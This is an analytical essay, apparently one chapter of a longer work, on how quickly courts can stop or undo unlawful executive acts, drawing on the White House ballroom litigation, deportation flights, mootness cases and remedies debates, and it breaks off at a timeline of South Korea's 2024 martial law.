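A federal court can act only if somebody with standing sues. To have standing, a plaintiff must face an injury that is concrete and particular to her, that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. Some people with a clear stake in a dispute still don't sue. In *Trump’s ‘lightning speed’ outpaces the courts*, a New York Times analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Aziz Huq argues that the Trump administration has unlawfully cut off funding to recipients who depend on it so heavily that even a temporary loss discourages them from suing.

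In an emergency, a plaintiff can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant without hearing the other side. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the defendant and usually takes weeks to obtain. A defendant who loses can appeal and ask for a stay, which suspends the injunction during the appeal. Appeals courts often start by granting an administrative stay, which briefly suspends the injunction while the judges read the papers.

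| Order | What the party asking must show | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Much the same as for an injunction, plus harm too immediate to wait for a full hearing | 14 days, which the judge can extend |
| Preliminary injunction | Likely success, likely irreparable harm, a favorable balance of harms, and the public interest | Until final judgment |
| Administrative stay | No settled test | A few days, in principle |
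| Stay pending appeal | A strong chance of winning and irreparable harm without a stay; courts also weigh harm to others and the public interest | Until the appeal ends |

Harm is irreparable if neither money nor a later ruling could make up for it. In *The Regrettable Rebirth of “Irreparable Harm to the Government”*, Yaradi points out that the tests for injunctions and stays nearly mirror each other. The plaintiff has to show irreparable harm without the injunction, and the government, seeking a stay, then tries to show that it will suffer irreparable harm with it. Yaradi adds that the Supreme Court does not consider itself bound by the usual four factors and has used several versions of the test for stays.

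In 1986 the appeals judge Richard Posner wrote the balance as a formula. Let $P$ be the chance that the plaintiff is right, $H_p$ the harm she suffers if the court wrongly refuses an injunction, and $H_d$ the harm the defendant suffers if the court wrongly grants one. The court should grant it if

$$P \times H_p > (1-P) \times H_d.$$

With $P = 0.6$, $H_p = 10$ and $H_d = 8$, the two sides of the formula are 6 and 3.2, so the plaintiff gets her injunction. Judges rarely assign numbers to these quantities, but the formula helps show what happens when the defendant keeps working while the courts deliberate.

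### The White House ballroom

On 20 October 2025 President Trump announced that work had begun on a ballroom where the East Wing of the White House stood. The National Trust for Historic Preservation, a nonprofit that Congress chartered in 1949, sued on 12 December. It had written to three federal bodies in October asking for a pause, without success (National Trust for Historic Preservation, 2025).

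| Date | Event | Days since 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | The Trust sues | 53 |
| 17 December | Judge Richard Leon refuses a temporary restraining order | 58 |
| 26 February 2026 | Leon refuses a preliminary injunction | 129 |
| 31 March | Leon grants one, but pauses it for an appeal | 162 |
| 17 April | The federal appeals court in Washington suspends it | 179 |
| 7 August | The appeals court upholds it, 2–1, but keeps it suspended for two more weeks | 291 |
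| 21 August | Chief Justice John Roberts suspends it again | 305 |
| 31 August | The Supreme Court suspends it, 5–4 | 315 |

A lawsuit filed in December could not have saved the East Wing. According to the National Trust for Historic Preservation's *Opposition to Petitioners’ Application for a Stay* (2026), bulldozers had flattened it within three days of the announcement. CBS News' *Trump plows ahead with construction plans as conservation group seeks guardrails* also reports that the demolition took only days, but the Supreme Court dates its end to December.

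A statute forbids putting up a building on federal parkland in Washington "without express authority of Congress", and Congress had passed no law about the new ballroom. The government relied on two general statutes, one about alterations and improvements to the White House and the other about managing national parks. In December its lawyers told Leon that above-ground work would start in April 2026 at the earliest and that nothing irreversible would happen before then, so he refused to stop the work. In February he refused again, because the office running the project was probably not an "agency" under the law the Trust had invoked. The Trust changed its legal theory, asked again on 5 March and won 26 days later. According to the Trust, above-ground work had still not begun.

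Judge Leon had therefore decided in time, but his injunction was suspended for almost its entire duration. The D.C. Circuit's order in *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service* (2026) extended Leon's own pause of the injunction to 17 April and sent the case back to him to consider a new claim that the ballroom was necessary for national security. On 16 April he narrowed the injunction to let the government build its underground military facility. The appeals court imposed an administrative stay the next day. That stay lasted 126 days, and the appeals judges never ruled on whether the government met the test for a longer one.

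Meanwhile, a crew of 250 worked on the White House ballroom 20 hours a day, seven days a week. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump admin says White House ballroom 'beyond the point of no return'* (2026) reported that the administration told the Supreme Court on 14 August that the project was 65% complete. Of the four stages of reaction lag, deciding was fast enough, but enforcing never happened.

The majority in the Supreme Court's *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026) found that the Trust probably lacked standing, and expressly did not rule on whether the ballroom project was legal. The Trust relied on one member, Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian in Washington who expected to visit the White House neighborhood about once a month and objected to the ballroom's height and bulk. The majority regarded her objection as mere distaste, and reasoned that if distaste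 were enough, almost any citizen could challenge almost anything the government did.

Roberts dissented, joined by the three justices appointed by Democratic presidents. He called the construction "likely unlawful" and compared Hoagland to plaintiffs in environmental cases. The Court has said that a wish to see a particular crocodile can support standing, and he saw no reason to treat a wish to see the White House differently. The majority answered that such a wish is necessary but not sufficient, and that the plaintiffs who won those cases had lost more than a view, for example because pollution kept them from swimming and fishing in a river. Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026) sides with the dissent. Roberts seems right that people mainly use a historic building by looking at it, so a rule that requires more leaves few people able to sue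 to protect one.

If the majority is right, the stays did no injustice, because Leon should never have granted the injunction. But nobody knew that during the 126 days of the appeals court's stay, and three of the four lower-court judges who ruled on the injunction thought the Trust should win. Steve Vladeck, a law professor who writes a newsletter about the Court, points out that Roberts contributed to the delay himself by pausing the injunction for the ten days before he dissented from suspending it further.

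The ruling left open whether anyone else could sue. In The Daily Beast's *Ex-Trump Aide Says Loophole Could Sink Trump’s Ballroom*, Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official, proposes that Congress sue, as the House of Representatives did in 2014 over health insurance subsidies. The ruling in that case took two years, and the government expected to have the ballroom's structure substantially finished by November 2026. *Trump Asks High Court To Make Ballroom Decision Permanent* (Buehler, 2026) reported on 10 November that the administration wanted the justices to make their temporary order final without further litigation.

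### How building raises the stakes of stopping

The majority also found that an injunction would do the government irreparable harm, partly because it would leave a structure half-built. It cited official statements that a freeze would cause structural problems and delay equipment needed for the underground facility. According to the Department of Justice's *Reply in Support of Application for Stay* (2026), the injunction would have left an unstable, unfinished structure 70 feet tall on the White House grounds.

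That structure did not exist when Leon ruled. In Posner's formula, suppose $H_d$ was 8 while the site was empty and rose to 20 once the frame was up. The court's view of the law has not changed, so $P$ is still 0.6. With $H_p$ at 10, the left-hand side is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, but the right-hand side is now $0.4 \times 20 = 8$, and the plaintiff loses her injunction. A government that expects a stay can improve its chances of getting the next one by building quickly while the first is in force.

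The Trust drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The government had said that nobody would be able to take down the finished building, and the Trust called this "the essence of irreparable harm". Courts often refuse to count harm that a party has brought on itself, and Leon had warned three times that the government might have to demolish what it built, so the courts could have discounted the risks of the half-built frame. The Justice Department replied that months of stays had allowed the work, and that it was hurrying because of threats to the president's safety, not to get ahead of the judges. But the dissent noted that the government had earlier told Leon the security reasons for the underground work were independent of the ballroom.

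Yaradi, writing as a law student, traces the history of a broader claim that the government suffers irreparable harm whenever a court blocks one of its policies. The claim grew out of a 1977 opinion by Justice William Rehnquist, ruling alone on a state's request for a stay. Roberts, also ruling alone, repeated the idea in 2012, and the full Court extended it in *Trump v. CASA* in June 2025. The claim in effect adds a fixed amount to $H_d$ in every case against the government. If the amount were 8, $H_d$ in the original example would be 16, the right-hand side would be 6.4, and the plaintiff would narrowly lose. Yaradi objects that the Court often counts this harm without weighing the harm to the plaintiff or the public.

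In 2025, the administration won 20 of the 25 emergency rulings the Supreme Court made on its actions. That 80% success rate overstates how easily the administration can get an injunction lifted, because government lawyers choose which losses to take to the Court. By the end of March 2026, they had filed 32 emergency applications, while a litigation tracker listed 233 active cases against administration actions.

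The government can sometimes measure the harm from a court order in dollars. On 2 October 2026 a judge stopped work on a border wall in the Big Bend region of Texas. Freedom Bunker's *No Such Thing* (2026) reports that an official put the unrecoverable cost of the halt at nearly half a million dollars a day. The Supreme Court lifted the injunction on 9 November, after 38 days, so the total would have been about $19 million. The Court mentioned the cost, but also thought the judge probably had no power to hear the case, because a 1996 law allows only constitutional challenges to such projects.

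### Whom an injunction protects

*CASA* is better known for limiting whom an injunction can protect. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered agencies to stop recognizing the citizenship of some children born in the United States. Several district judges blocked the order for everyone nationwide. On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power that Congress gave the federal courts. The Court said an injunction may give the plaintiffs full relief but should go no further than that.

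Suppose an unlawful order takes a benefit from 100,000 people and 200 of them sue. Before *CASA*, one judge could protect them all in an afternoon. Now an injunction covers only the 200, and the reaction lag continues for the other 99,800 until they sue or join a class action, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. Class actions can be quick. Less than two weeks after *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order for a nationwide class of children. But the judge has to find that the members' claims are similar enough, and a government can contest that finding.

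This part of *CASA* matters little when an act cannot be divided. The ballroom could not be built for some people and not for others, so an injunction protecting only Hoagland would have stopped it for everyone. The majority in the ballroom case instead cited *CASA* to support its view that an injunction exceeding a court's authority harms the government.

The Court did not decide whether judges can still cancel a federal regulation for the whole country, which they have long done under a 1946 statute on administrative procedure. IBTimes UK's *Trump Asks Supreme Court To 'Return the Lower Courts to Their Proper Role'* (2026) reports that the administration asked the Court in October 2026 to end that practice too. Some Republican-led states have defended the practice, while the Biden administration questioned it in 2023. If the administration wins, an agency could keep applying a rule to anyone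 who had not sued, even after a court found the rule unlawful.

### Eighty minutes over Texas

In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans whom officials accused of belonging to a gang. Lawyers for five detainees filed *J.G.G. v. Trump* in Washington shortly after 1 a.m. on 15 March, before the White House had published the proclamation invoking the act. That morning Judge James Boasberg barred the government from deporting the five, and they stayed in the country. He set a hearing for 5 p.m. on whether to protect everyone else the proclamation covered.

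After about 20 minutes, Boasberg adjourned so that the government's lawyer could find out whether any flights were imminent. Two planes took off from Texas during the break. At about 6:45 p.m., some 80 minutes after the first takeoff, Boasberg ordered the government to halt the deportations and bring back any planes in the air. His written order followed about 40 minutes later. The planes continued to El Salvador and landed after midnight Washington time. The government handed over more than 130 Venezuelans for imprisonment under the proclamation.

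The government and Boasberg disagreed about when the removal was complete. The government argued that only the written order bound it, and that it had already removed the men by then because they had left American airspace. Boasberg thought the government still had custody of the men and could have turned the planes around. By his definition, the court had acted about five hours before the removal was complete. In April he found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt. An appeals panel threw out that finding in August, but the dispute continued.

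The Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's orders on 7 April 2025, by 5–4, because the detainees should have sued where the government was holding them. But it said that the government must give people notice and a chance to go to court before deporting them under the act. Less than two weeks later, lawyers learned that officials were preparing to deport another group from Texas. They asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and it forbade the deportations at about 1 a.m. on 19 April, within a day of the request, so those men did not leave. What had happened to the first group probably made the justices more willing to act at night. In May the Court ruled that about 24 hours' notice, with no information on how to contest a deportation, was not enough.

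### Courts that arrived in time

President Maithripala Sirisena of Sri Lanka dissolved parliament on 9 November 2018. Two weeks earlier he had dismissed the prime minister, Ranil Wickremesinghe, and named Mahinda Rajapaksa in his place, but Rajapaksa could not get a majority. Opposition parties and others petitioned the Supreme Court on 12 November, and the next day it suspended the dissolution until it could hear the case. Parliament met on 14 November and voted against Rajapaksa. On 13 December seven judges ruled unanimously that the dissolution was unconstitutional, and Wickremesinghe returned as prime minister three days later.

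Several things made it possible to stop the dissolution in four days. Sri Lanka's constitution barred the president from dissolving parliament during its first four and a half years unless two-thirds of its members asked him to, and this parliament had sat for just over three. The petitioners could go straight to the highest court, so no higher court could stay its order. The court also had time, because Sirisena had set the new election for 5 January, 57 days after the dissolution. Until then, undoing the dissolution required little more than letting the members return to parliament.

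A judge can also prepare to stop an action before it begins. Trump plans a 250-foot arch across the Potomac from the Lincoln Memorial, and opponents sued before anyone broke ground. According to Freedom Bunker's *Judge Slams Brakes On Trump’s 250-Foot Arch Within Hours Of Final Approval* (2026), Judge Tanya Chutkan ordered the administration in September to give 48 hours' notice of any activity at the site, and later to tell her within an hour of any decision by the planning commission. The commission approved the arch on 5 November after a nine-and-a-half-hour hearing. Hindustan Times' *Federal judge halts construction of Trump-backed Washington memorial arch* (2026) reports that Chutkan stopped the project for 14 days just over an hour after the hearing ended. On 18 November, ABC News' *Judge issues 14-day extension of order blocking Trump's memorial arch in DC* (2026) reported that the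 order had been extended by 14 days.

Because of the duty to notify the court, detecting the action took much less time, and the lawyers had already argued about what kind of act it would be. Standing was also easier to establish because the plaintiffs included Virginia and the District of Columbia, which could point to the cost of managing the extra traffic.

| Act | Time until the first broad order against it | Did the order hold? |
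|---|---|---|
| Deportation flights, March 2025 | About 80 minutes after the first takeoff | No, the planes flew on |
| Planned deportations from Texas, April 2025 | Before departure | Yes |
| Dissolution of Sri Lanka's parliament, 2018 | 4 days | Yes |
| White House ballroom, 2025–26 | 162 days after demolition began | No, judges suspended it |
| Washington arch, 2026 | About an hour after approval, before work began | Yes, and the judge extended it |

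These cases show that a court's speed has to be judged against how long the act takes. Eighty minutes was too slow to stop a flight, but four days was easily fast enough for an election two months away. Of the two orders that failed, Boasberg's came after takeoff and the government did not carry it out, while other judges suspended Leon's before it could stop anything. Because the cases are well known, they cannot show how fast courts usually are.

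### In defense of slow courts

Samuel Bray, a law professor at the University of Chicago, defends judicial restraint in the Philadelphia Inquirer analysis. People obey courts even in the bitterest disputes, and Bray thinks this power comes with constraints. Judges have to wait for someone to bring them a dispute, and they can decide it only for plaintiffs with a real stake. A court that ignored those limits to stop a president in time might lose some of its authority. This argument is serious because enforcement depends on officials' willingness to obey.

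Fast rulings are also more likely to be wrong. When Leon first ruled on the ballroom, five days after the Trust sued, he relied on assurances that nothing irreversible was about to happen and that the underground work would not determine the ballroom's size. The government later argued that the ballroom and the facility beneath it were inseparable. A longer hearing might have exposed the problem. Haste can also lead a judge to stop something lawful, and a president who loses a year of a four-year term to a mistaken injunction cannot get it back.

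Universal injunctions raised the risk that courts would wrongly block a lawful policy. Opponents could file in several courts, choose judges likely to agree with them, and stop the policy nationwide by winning once, while the government had to win every case. Suppose ten groups challenge a lawful policy and each has a 20% chance of persuading a judge to block it. If the cases were independent, the chance that at least one group would succeed would be $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The true figure would be lower because judges read one another's opinions, but the problem is real, and presidents of both parties have complained about it.

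The White House treats speed as a virtue in itself. Its spokesman, Davis Ingle, told the Times that Trump was moving "at lightning speed" because there was no time to waste. The ballroom statute requires the president to get permission from Congress first, and a president who skips that step saves time at the legislature's expense, even if voters often want a government that acts quickly. Solicitor General John Sauer, who now represents the administration before the Supreme Court, asked the justices to avoid haste when he was Trump's private lawyer in the prosecution over the 2020 election. He urged them to resolve Trump's claim of immunity cautiously and without breakneck speed. They ruled in July 2024, too late for a trial before that year's election.

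A court's careful deliberation does less damage if the disputed act stops in the meantime. In August 2026 the Trust offered to speed up the ballroom case so that the Supreme Court could hear it in October or November, with above-ground work paused until then. The government answered that every day of delay put the president at risk. According to the Trust, the government did not expect the ballroom to be usable until a few months before the president's term ended in January 2029.

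## What courts can undo once an action is complete

Unwinding an unlawful act means restoring, after a ruling, the position that existed before it. How far a court can do this depends largely on what the act changed. A court can order the refund of an unlawful tax years after someone paid it, but no court could have brought back the East Wing of the White House after its demolition. A court must also be satisfied that there is still a dispute to decide.

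### When a case becomes moot

Under the mootness doctrine, a court will not decide a dispute in which it can no longer grant effective relief. In 2020, for example, the US Supreme Court declined to rule on New York City's limits on transporting guns because the city had already given the gun owners the rule change they had asked for.

After an unlawful act is complete, people injured by officials can often still sue for money, and a court can order officials to return what they took, so completion alone does not make a case moot. The plaintiffs mainly lose the chance of an order governing future conduct. In January 2026, Judge Katherine Menendez issued an injunction to protect protesters in Minnesota from immigration agents during Operation Metro Surge, a large deployment. An appeals court reversed her order, and in February the government announced the end of the surge. According to FOX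 9's *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed*, Menendez then dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could no longer show that they were in immediate danger. Formally, they lacked standing, but the practical effect was the same as mootness. She also refused to order the government to hand over its records of the operation.

Courts will still hear a case about an act that has ended if such acts are always too short to litigate and the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to suffer one again. Under the voluntary cessation exception, they will also hear a case when the defendant stopped only because someone sued, unless he shows that he cannot reasonably be expected to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List, and an official had sworn that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme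 Court unanimously let the case continue because the official's statement did not rule out relisting him if he did similar things in future.

The audit office closure shows why this exception matters. The closure takes 10 days, and the faster court can stop it on day 9. Suppose the president halts work at the end of day 8, says he has dropped the plan, and gets the case dismissed. He can then restart and finish in two days. Even if everyone recognized the restart at once, a court order would take four days to reach the officials, one for the ruling and three for delivery. If the judge had instead kept the case open and issued an injunction during the pause, the officials would already know that they must not resume.

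### The Anti-Weaponization Fund

In January 2026, President Trump sued the Internal Revenue Service over a contractor's leak of his tax returns. The Justice Department settled the case on 18 May. Trump would receive an apology but no money, and the government would create a $1.776 billion fund for people who said officials had misused their power against them. According to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), five members, whom the president could remove, would have decided the claims under procedures they could keep secret. Members of both parties objected that the money might go to people who had stormed the Capitol.

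Andrew Floyd, a fired prosecutor who had worked on the Capitol cases, sued with several others on 22 May (Shaw, 2026, *Judge orders DOJ to produce discovery in 'Anti-Weaponization Fund' case*). A week later, Judge Leonie Brinkema temporarily blocked the Anti-Weaponization Fund so that no money could leave it irreversibly. The Justice Department had given itself 60 days to arrange the transfer, and only 11 had passed since the settlement.

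Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, told a House committee on 2 June that the fund was not going forward. CBS News' *DOJ confirms in court papers the "anti-weaponization fund" isn't going forward* reports that he refused to commit to this in writing, and that Trump called the fund a "beautiful thing" the next day. On 5 June the department asked judges in Virginia and Washington to treat the lawsuits against the fund as moot.

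The judge in Washington relied on the department's statements and declined to block the fund, but warned the department (Tillman, 2026, *Judge declines action on 'weaponization' fund while warning DOJ*). In Virginia, Brinkema issued an injunction on 12 June. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2026) barred officials from creating the fund, paying from it, destroying its records or reviving it under another name, and required them to return any money they had already moved.

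Brinkema also offered the government a way to end the case. The treasury secretary, the associate attorney general and Blanche could each declare, under penalty of perjury, that the fund would not proceed in any manner or under any name. Lying in such a declaration is a crime, so an official who signed one would take a personal risk that he did not take when he reassured reporters.

The officials declined to sign declarations. The department told the court that the declarations were unnecessary and that compelling testimony from senior officials raised separation-of-powers concerns. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Rejects Judge Request to Certify $1.8 Billion Fund Nixed* carried a statement accusing Brinkema of trying to give herself the power to approve all the department's future settlements. On 24 June she ruled that the case was not moot. Law & Crime's *Judge uses DOJ's 'unwillingness' to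 declare 'anti-weaponization' fund to dig deeper* quotes her reply that she had compelled nothing and had "simply offered the option" of a short declaration.

The government's position improved after Blanche testified under oath on 15 July that the fund was dead and formally terminated it on 2 August. According to Boston 25 News' *Judge isn't swayed by government's claims that plans for an 'anti-weaponization fund'*, two Republican senators had wanted the promise in writing before they would support his nomination as attorney general. Because he needed their support, they were probably harder to refuse than Brinkema. At a hearing on 18 September, she still thought the issues were "alive and kicking" because Trump kept supporting the fund in public, but she did not rule that day.

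If the fund is really abandoned, the injunction does the government little harm, since it forbids only what the government says it will not do. But that is true of almost any abandoned policy, and a judge who kept every such case open would spend much of her time supervising plans that nobody meant to revive. The contradictory statements by Trump and his officials make the argument for keeping this case open stronger than most.

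### From a suspended parliament to an empty agency

Oman Observer's *Judges keep calling Trump's actions illegal* (2025), an analysis of court rulings from May 2025, sorts unlawful acts by how easily courts could undo them, rating the dismissal of board members as easy and the takeover of an institute as harder. The table extends this comparison to six acts that changed different kinds of things.

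| What the act changed | Act | Main ruling | Restoration | Days from act to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status: the UK Parliament | 10 September 2019 | 24 September 2019 | 25 September 2019 | 15 |
| Property: American steel mills | 8 April 1952 | 2 June 1952 | 2 June 1952 | 55 |
| Money: US tariffs | From 4 February 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Refund claims opened on 20 April 2026 | 440 |
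| A person: Kilmar Abrego Garcia | 15 March 2025 | 10 April 2025 | 6 June 2025 | 83 |
| An organization: the US Institute of Peace | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 21 May 2025, but only until 27 June | 65 |
| An organization: USAID | From 20 January 2025 | 18 March 2025 | None | – |

In 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, advised the Queen to prorogue (suspend) Parliament for five weeks shortly before Britain was due to leave the European Union. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Miller II* that he had shown no reasonable justification and that the suspension was void. Parliament had therefore never been suspended, and it met the next day without needing Johnson or the Queen to recall it. Bills that had lapsed because of the suspension were restored. One bill had received royal assent during the ceremony that announced the suspension, so the Queen had to approve it again.

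*Miller II* needed almost no enforcement, because it didn't require anyone to do something they could refuse to do. A legal status is not always so easy to restore. In May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton ordered the reinstatement of two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programs. Trump had removed them in January, leaving the board with too few members to act. In the meantime, its employees had to publish a study of airport face scanners as an informal staff report, without recommendations from members. An appeals court later suspended Walton's order.

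President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, hours before a strike that he feared would disrupt supplies for the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held that he had no power to do this, and he returned the mills the same day. Returning them was easy partly because the companies' own managers had kept running them under government direction.

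The Supreme Court had also kept the seizure reversible. In May it suspended a lower judge's injunction against the seizure, but it barred the government from changing wages without the companies' consent while the case continued. Even if the companies got their mills back, they would have had great difficulty reversing a pay rise for hundreds of thousands of workers. The stays in the ballroom case, by contrast, let construction continue.

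Money should be easy to return because dollars are interchangeable. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 law on economic emergencies did not authorize the tariffs Trump had imposed under it. The majority did not decide the question of refunds. Customs officials counted about 330,000 importers who had paid about $166 billion. In March 2026, a judge of the Court of International Trade ordered relief for all of them, including those who had not sued, and an online claims system opened in April.

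The refunds go to the importers who paid the duty. A shop that paid a supplier more because of the tariffs has no claim on the Treasury, and neither do the shop's customers. A refund does not reopen a business that failed while waiting for it. The court can order the return of recorded payments, but it cannot reverse the tariffs' effects on prices and orders throughout the economy.

Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran living in Maryland, was in prison in El Salvador when the courts ruled on his deportation. An immigration judge had barred the government from sending him there, and officials called the deportation an administrative error. On 4 April 2025, Judge Paula Xinis ordered his return. Six days later, the Supreme Court agreed that the government must "facilitate" his release, but told her to clarify the rest of her order in a way that respected the president's role in foreign affairs.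 Officials argued for weeks that only El Salvador could release him. They brought him back on 6 June to face charges of smuggling migrants, which he denied.

The Supreme Court ruled in Kilmar Abrego Garcia's case 26 days after his deportation, and the government took another 57 days to return him, so enforcement accounted for more than two-thirds of the lag. No order could undo the weeks he had spent in a Salvadoran prison, where he says guards beat him. Most of the Venezuelans deported the same day under the Alien Enemies Act waited longer, until a prisoner exchange in July sent them to Venezuela.

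An organization is harder to restore because many people must each decide to come back. Congress founded the US Institute of Peace to look for peaceful solutions to conflicts abroad. In March 2025, Trump administration officials took over its headquarters and dismissed most of its staff. Nine weeks later, Judge Beryl Howell ruled that the takeover was unlawful, reinstated the institute's leaders and canceled the transfer of its building to another agency. A separate lawsuit over the institute's other employees was still pending. The leaders returned two days after Howell's ruling and held the building for 37 days, until an appeals court suspended the ruling and the administration regained control.

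Suppose that each week, 5% of an agency's dismissed staff who are still available take other jobs. After nine weeks, $0.95^9$, or about 63%, are still available. But if a project needs five particular specialists who decide independently, the chance that all five are still available is $0.63^5$, or about 10%. The agency might therefore rehire most of its people and still be unable to do much of its former work. In practice colleagues influence one another, so they might return together if they trusted the ruling to last, or stay away together if they expected an appeals court to suspend it.

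Congress might also stop funding an organization that has barely functioned for a year. The Oman Observer analysis points out that the president's unlawful closure of the institute would then have been a head start on a lawful one. Congress would in effect be accepting the closure, which is more likely if little of the institute is left to save.

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was much larger than the institute and lost more. Trump froze foreign aid on his first day back in office, and by 10 March 2025 his secretary of state had announced that 83% of the agency's programs were being canceled. On 18 March, Judge Theodore Chuang found that dismantling the agency probably violated the Constitution in several ways. He ordered officials to restore employees' access to their email and other systems, but did not revive the canceled programs. An appeals court suspended his order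 ten days later, and the State Department took over the remaining programs in July.

The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to leave in place an order to pay aid groups for work they had already finished. The groups could recover the money they were owed, but their patients abroad still lost care when the programs closed. Anderson (2025) observes in *The D.C. Circuit Has Quietly Set the Rules for Dismantling Government* that a statute still required the executive branch to contain USAID, so an agency can apparently continue to exist in law after losing nearly everything that made it useful.

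### When the only remedy is money

Schmidt and Metzger argue in *Some Realism About Constitutional Remedies* that a court's choice of remedy should depend on how willingly officials obey the law. Most legal limits work because officials apply them without waiting for a lawsuit. Schmidt and Metzger contrast such officials with the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only to predict what courts will force him to do. They think Trump fits the description. Asked whether he had to uphold the Constitution, he replied that he did not know, but that his lawyers would follow the Supreme Court.

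An unscrupulous official who faces only damages can achieve all his aims and let the government pay. Schmidt and Metzger give the example of a president who unlawfully fires the chair of the Federal Reserve. If the court can award only back pay, the president gains influence over monetary policy for about $250,600 a year, the chair's salary in 2025. The money usually comes from a permanent fund for judgments against the government, often years later.

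Damages are an even weaker deterrent when the government withholds money it already owed. Suppose it unlawfully cancels 100 grants of $1 million each. If 40 recipients sue and 30 win, it pays $30 million and keeps $70 million. If all 100 sue and win, it pays the $100 million it originally owed, plus perhaps some interest and legal fees, but it has still halted the programs for several years. Many recipients are nonprofits that would have closed by then, and they may struggle to prove a financial loss when their real loss is being unable to run a clinic or finish a study.

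An injunction also binds the president's subordinates, who risk contempt of court if they disobey. Schmidt and Metzger hope that some of them will be more scrupulous than he is, and that a court order will strengthen those already urging him to comply.

The opposing view is that many of these disputes belong in other tribunals. People can sue the United States for money only where Congress has consented. The Tucker Act sends large contract claims to the Court of Federal Claims, which generally cannot issue injunctions. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court found 5–4 that the Act probably covered a dispute over canceled education grants. Four months later, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, it let a district court strike down a policy for canceling grants but not order payment of the canceled grants. Only Justice Amy Coney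 Barrett agreed with both parts of the ruling. A grantee may now have to bring two suits, usually one after the other, because the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim while another court is considering much the same facts.

Defenders of this division can argue that Congress chose it, and that courts should not enlarge their own powers because they distrust a particular president. They can also argue that if the government later wins, it may be unable to recover money it paid under an injunction. The administration made this point in a dispute over broadcasters that depend on federal grants. According to Anderson, most judges of the D.C. Circuit were more concerned that the broadcasters would collapse without the money, and allowed the payments during the appeal.

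In the same set of cases, the D.C. Circuit kept on hold an order protecting jobs at Voice of America, a government broadcaster. A majority seemed to accept that most federal employment disputes belong before the Merit Systems Protection Board and similar bodies, which cannot readily grant interim relief either. The agency fired 600 contractors while the judges were considering the case. But the court left the trial judge free to intervene if the cuts prevented the broadcaster from doing what its statute requires.

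The argument over whether courts can reinstate senior officials is partly about history. Justice Neil Gorsuch has suggested that courts of equity, which traditionally issued injunctions, had no power at the nation's founding to stop the removal of an official. Schmidt and Metzger reply that courts of law could restore people to office, and that federal courts inherited both sets of powers when Congress and the judiciary merged the two systems in 1938. Their argument seems stronger. Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board. In June 2026, an injunction was keeping her in office, and Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, still listed her case as pending.

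The dispute over grants is harder to settle. Congress may have designed its remedies for officials who usually obey the law, so that they work badly against an official who doesn't. That would be a good reason for Congress to change the remedies, but it doesn't show that judges may change them. Schmidt and Metzger accept that Congress has a wide choice of remedies, and mainly ask courts not to read ambiguous statutes as ruling out injunctions. They also concede that a president is less likely to defy a court that awards only damages, though they see little value in his obeying an order that doesn't stop him.

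### How often officials disobey

According to Schmidt and Metzger, no president has ever publicly defied a judgment of the Supreme Court. Compliance with lower courts has been worse. The Washington Post examined 165 lawsuits in which courts had ruled against the second Trump administration by July 2025, and found that it was accused of defying or frustrating the courts in 57 of them, about a third. Some of those accusations may be unfair, since plaintiffs have a motive to make them. But in January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders that he said immigration authorities had violated in 74 cases. Most involved individual detainees during the same surge that led to the protesters' lawsuit. The number of cases probably explains some of the failures, but failing to carry out a release order keeps a person detained whatever the cause.

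Officials more often dispute what an order means than openly defy it, as they did over the word "facilitate" and over whether Boasberg's spoken order about the deportation flights was binding. The legal scholars Daniel Deacon and Leah Litman call this "legalistic noncompliance". It slows the court's response because a judge has to establish that officials violated the order before she can act on the violation.

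Judges can punish disobedience as contempt, but they rarely succeed in punishing a federal agency. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, found in a 2018 study that higher courts almost always blocked the fines or imprisonment that trial judges wanted to impose. He concluded that agencies comply mainly because officials and the people around them share a strong norm of obeying courts. A finding of contempt can shame an official who cares what those people think, but it has much less effect on one whose colleagues would congratulate her for defying the court.

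A judge already handling a case can respond quickly. In April 2025 an appeals panel let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dismiss employees, but only those it found unnecessary after a "particularized assessment". Days later, the bureau sent dismissal notices to the vast majority of its staff. Judge Amy Berman Jackson, who had been handling the case for two months, suspended the dismissals the next day and began asking whether anyone had made the assessment. The government appealed to keep the bureau's leaders from testifying about it, and the panel restored her original ban on mass layoffs while the appeal continued.

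## How fast legislatures can respond

A legislature can act against a president without waiting for a lawsuit, but its members have to meet first. Someone has to convene them, and enough of them have to reach the chamber to form a quorum. They then have to vote for a response, and soldiers and officials have to obey it. South Korea's National Assembly completed these steps in six hours in December 2024. The US Congress can take months, or never finish, even when nobody is keeping its members out of the building.

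### Seoul, 3–4 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a surprise television address late on a Tuesday night. Most of the times below come from Won's *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* (2024). Other accounts differ by a few minutes, except about when soldiers entered the building.

| Time | Event | Time since the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 10:28 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law | – |
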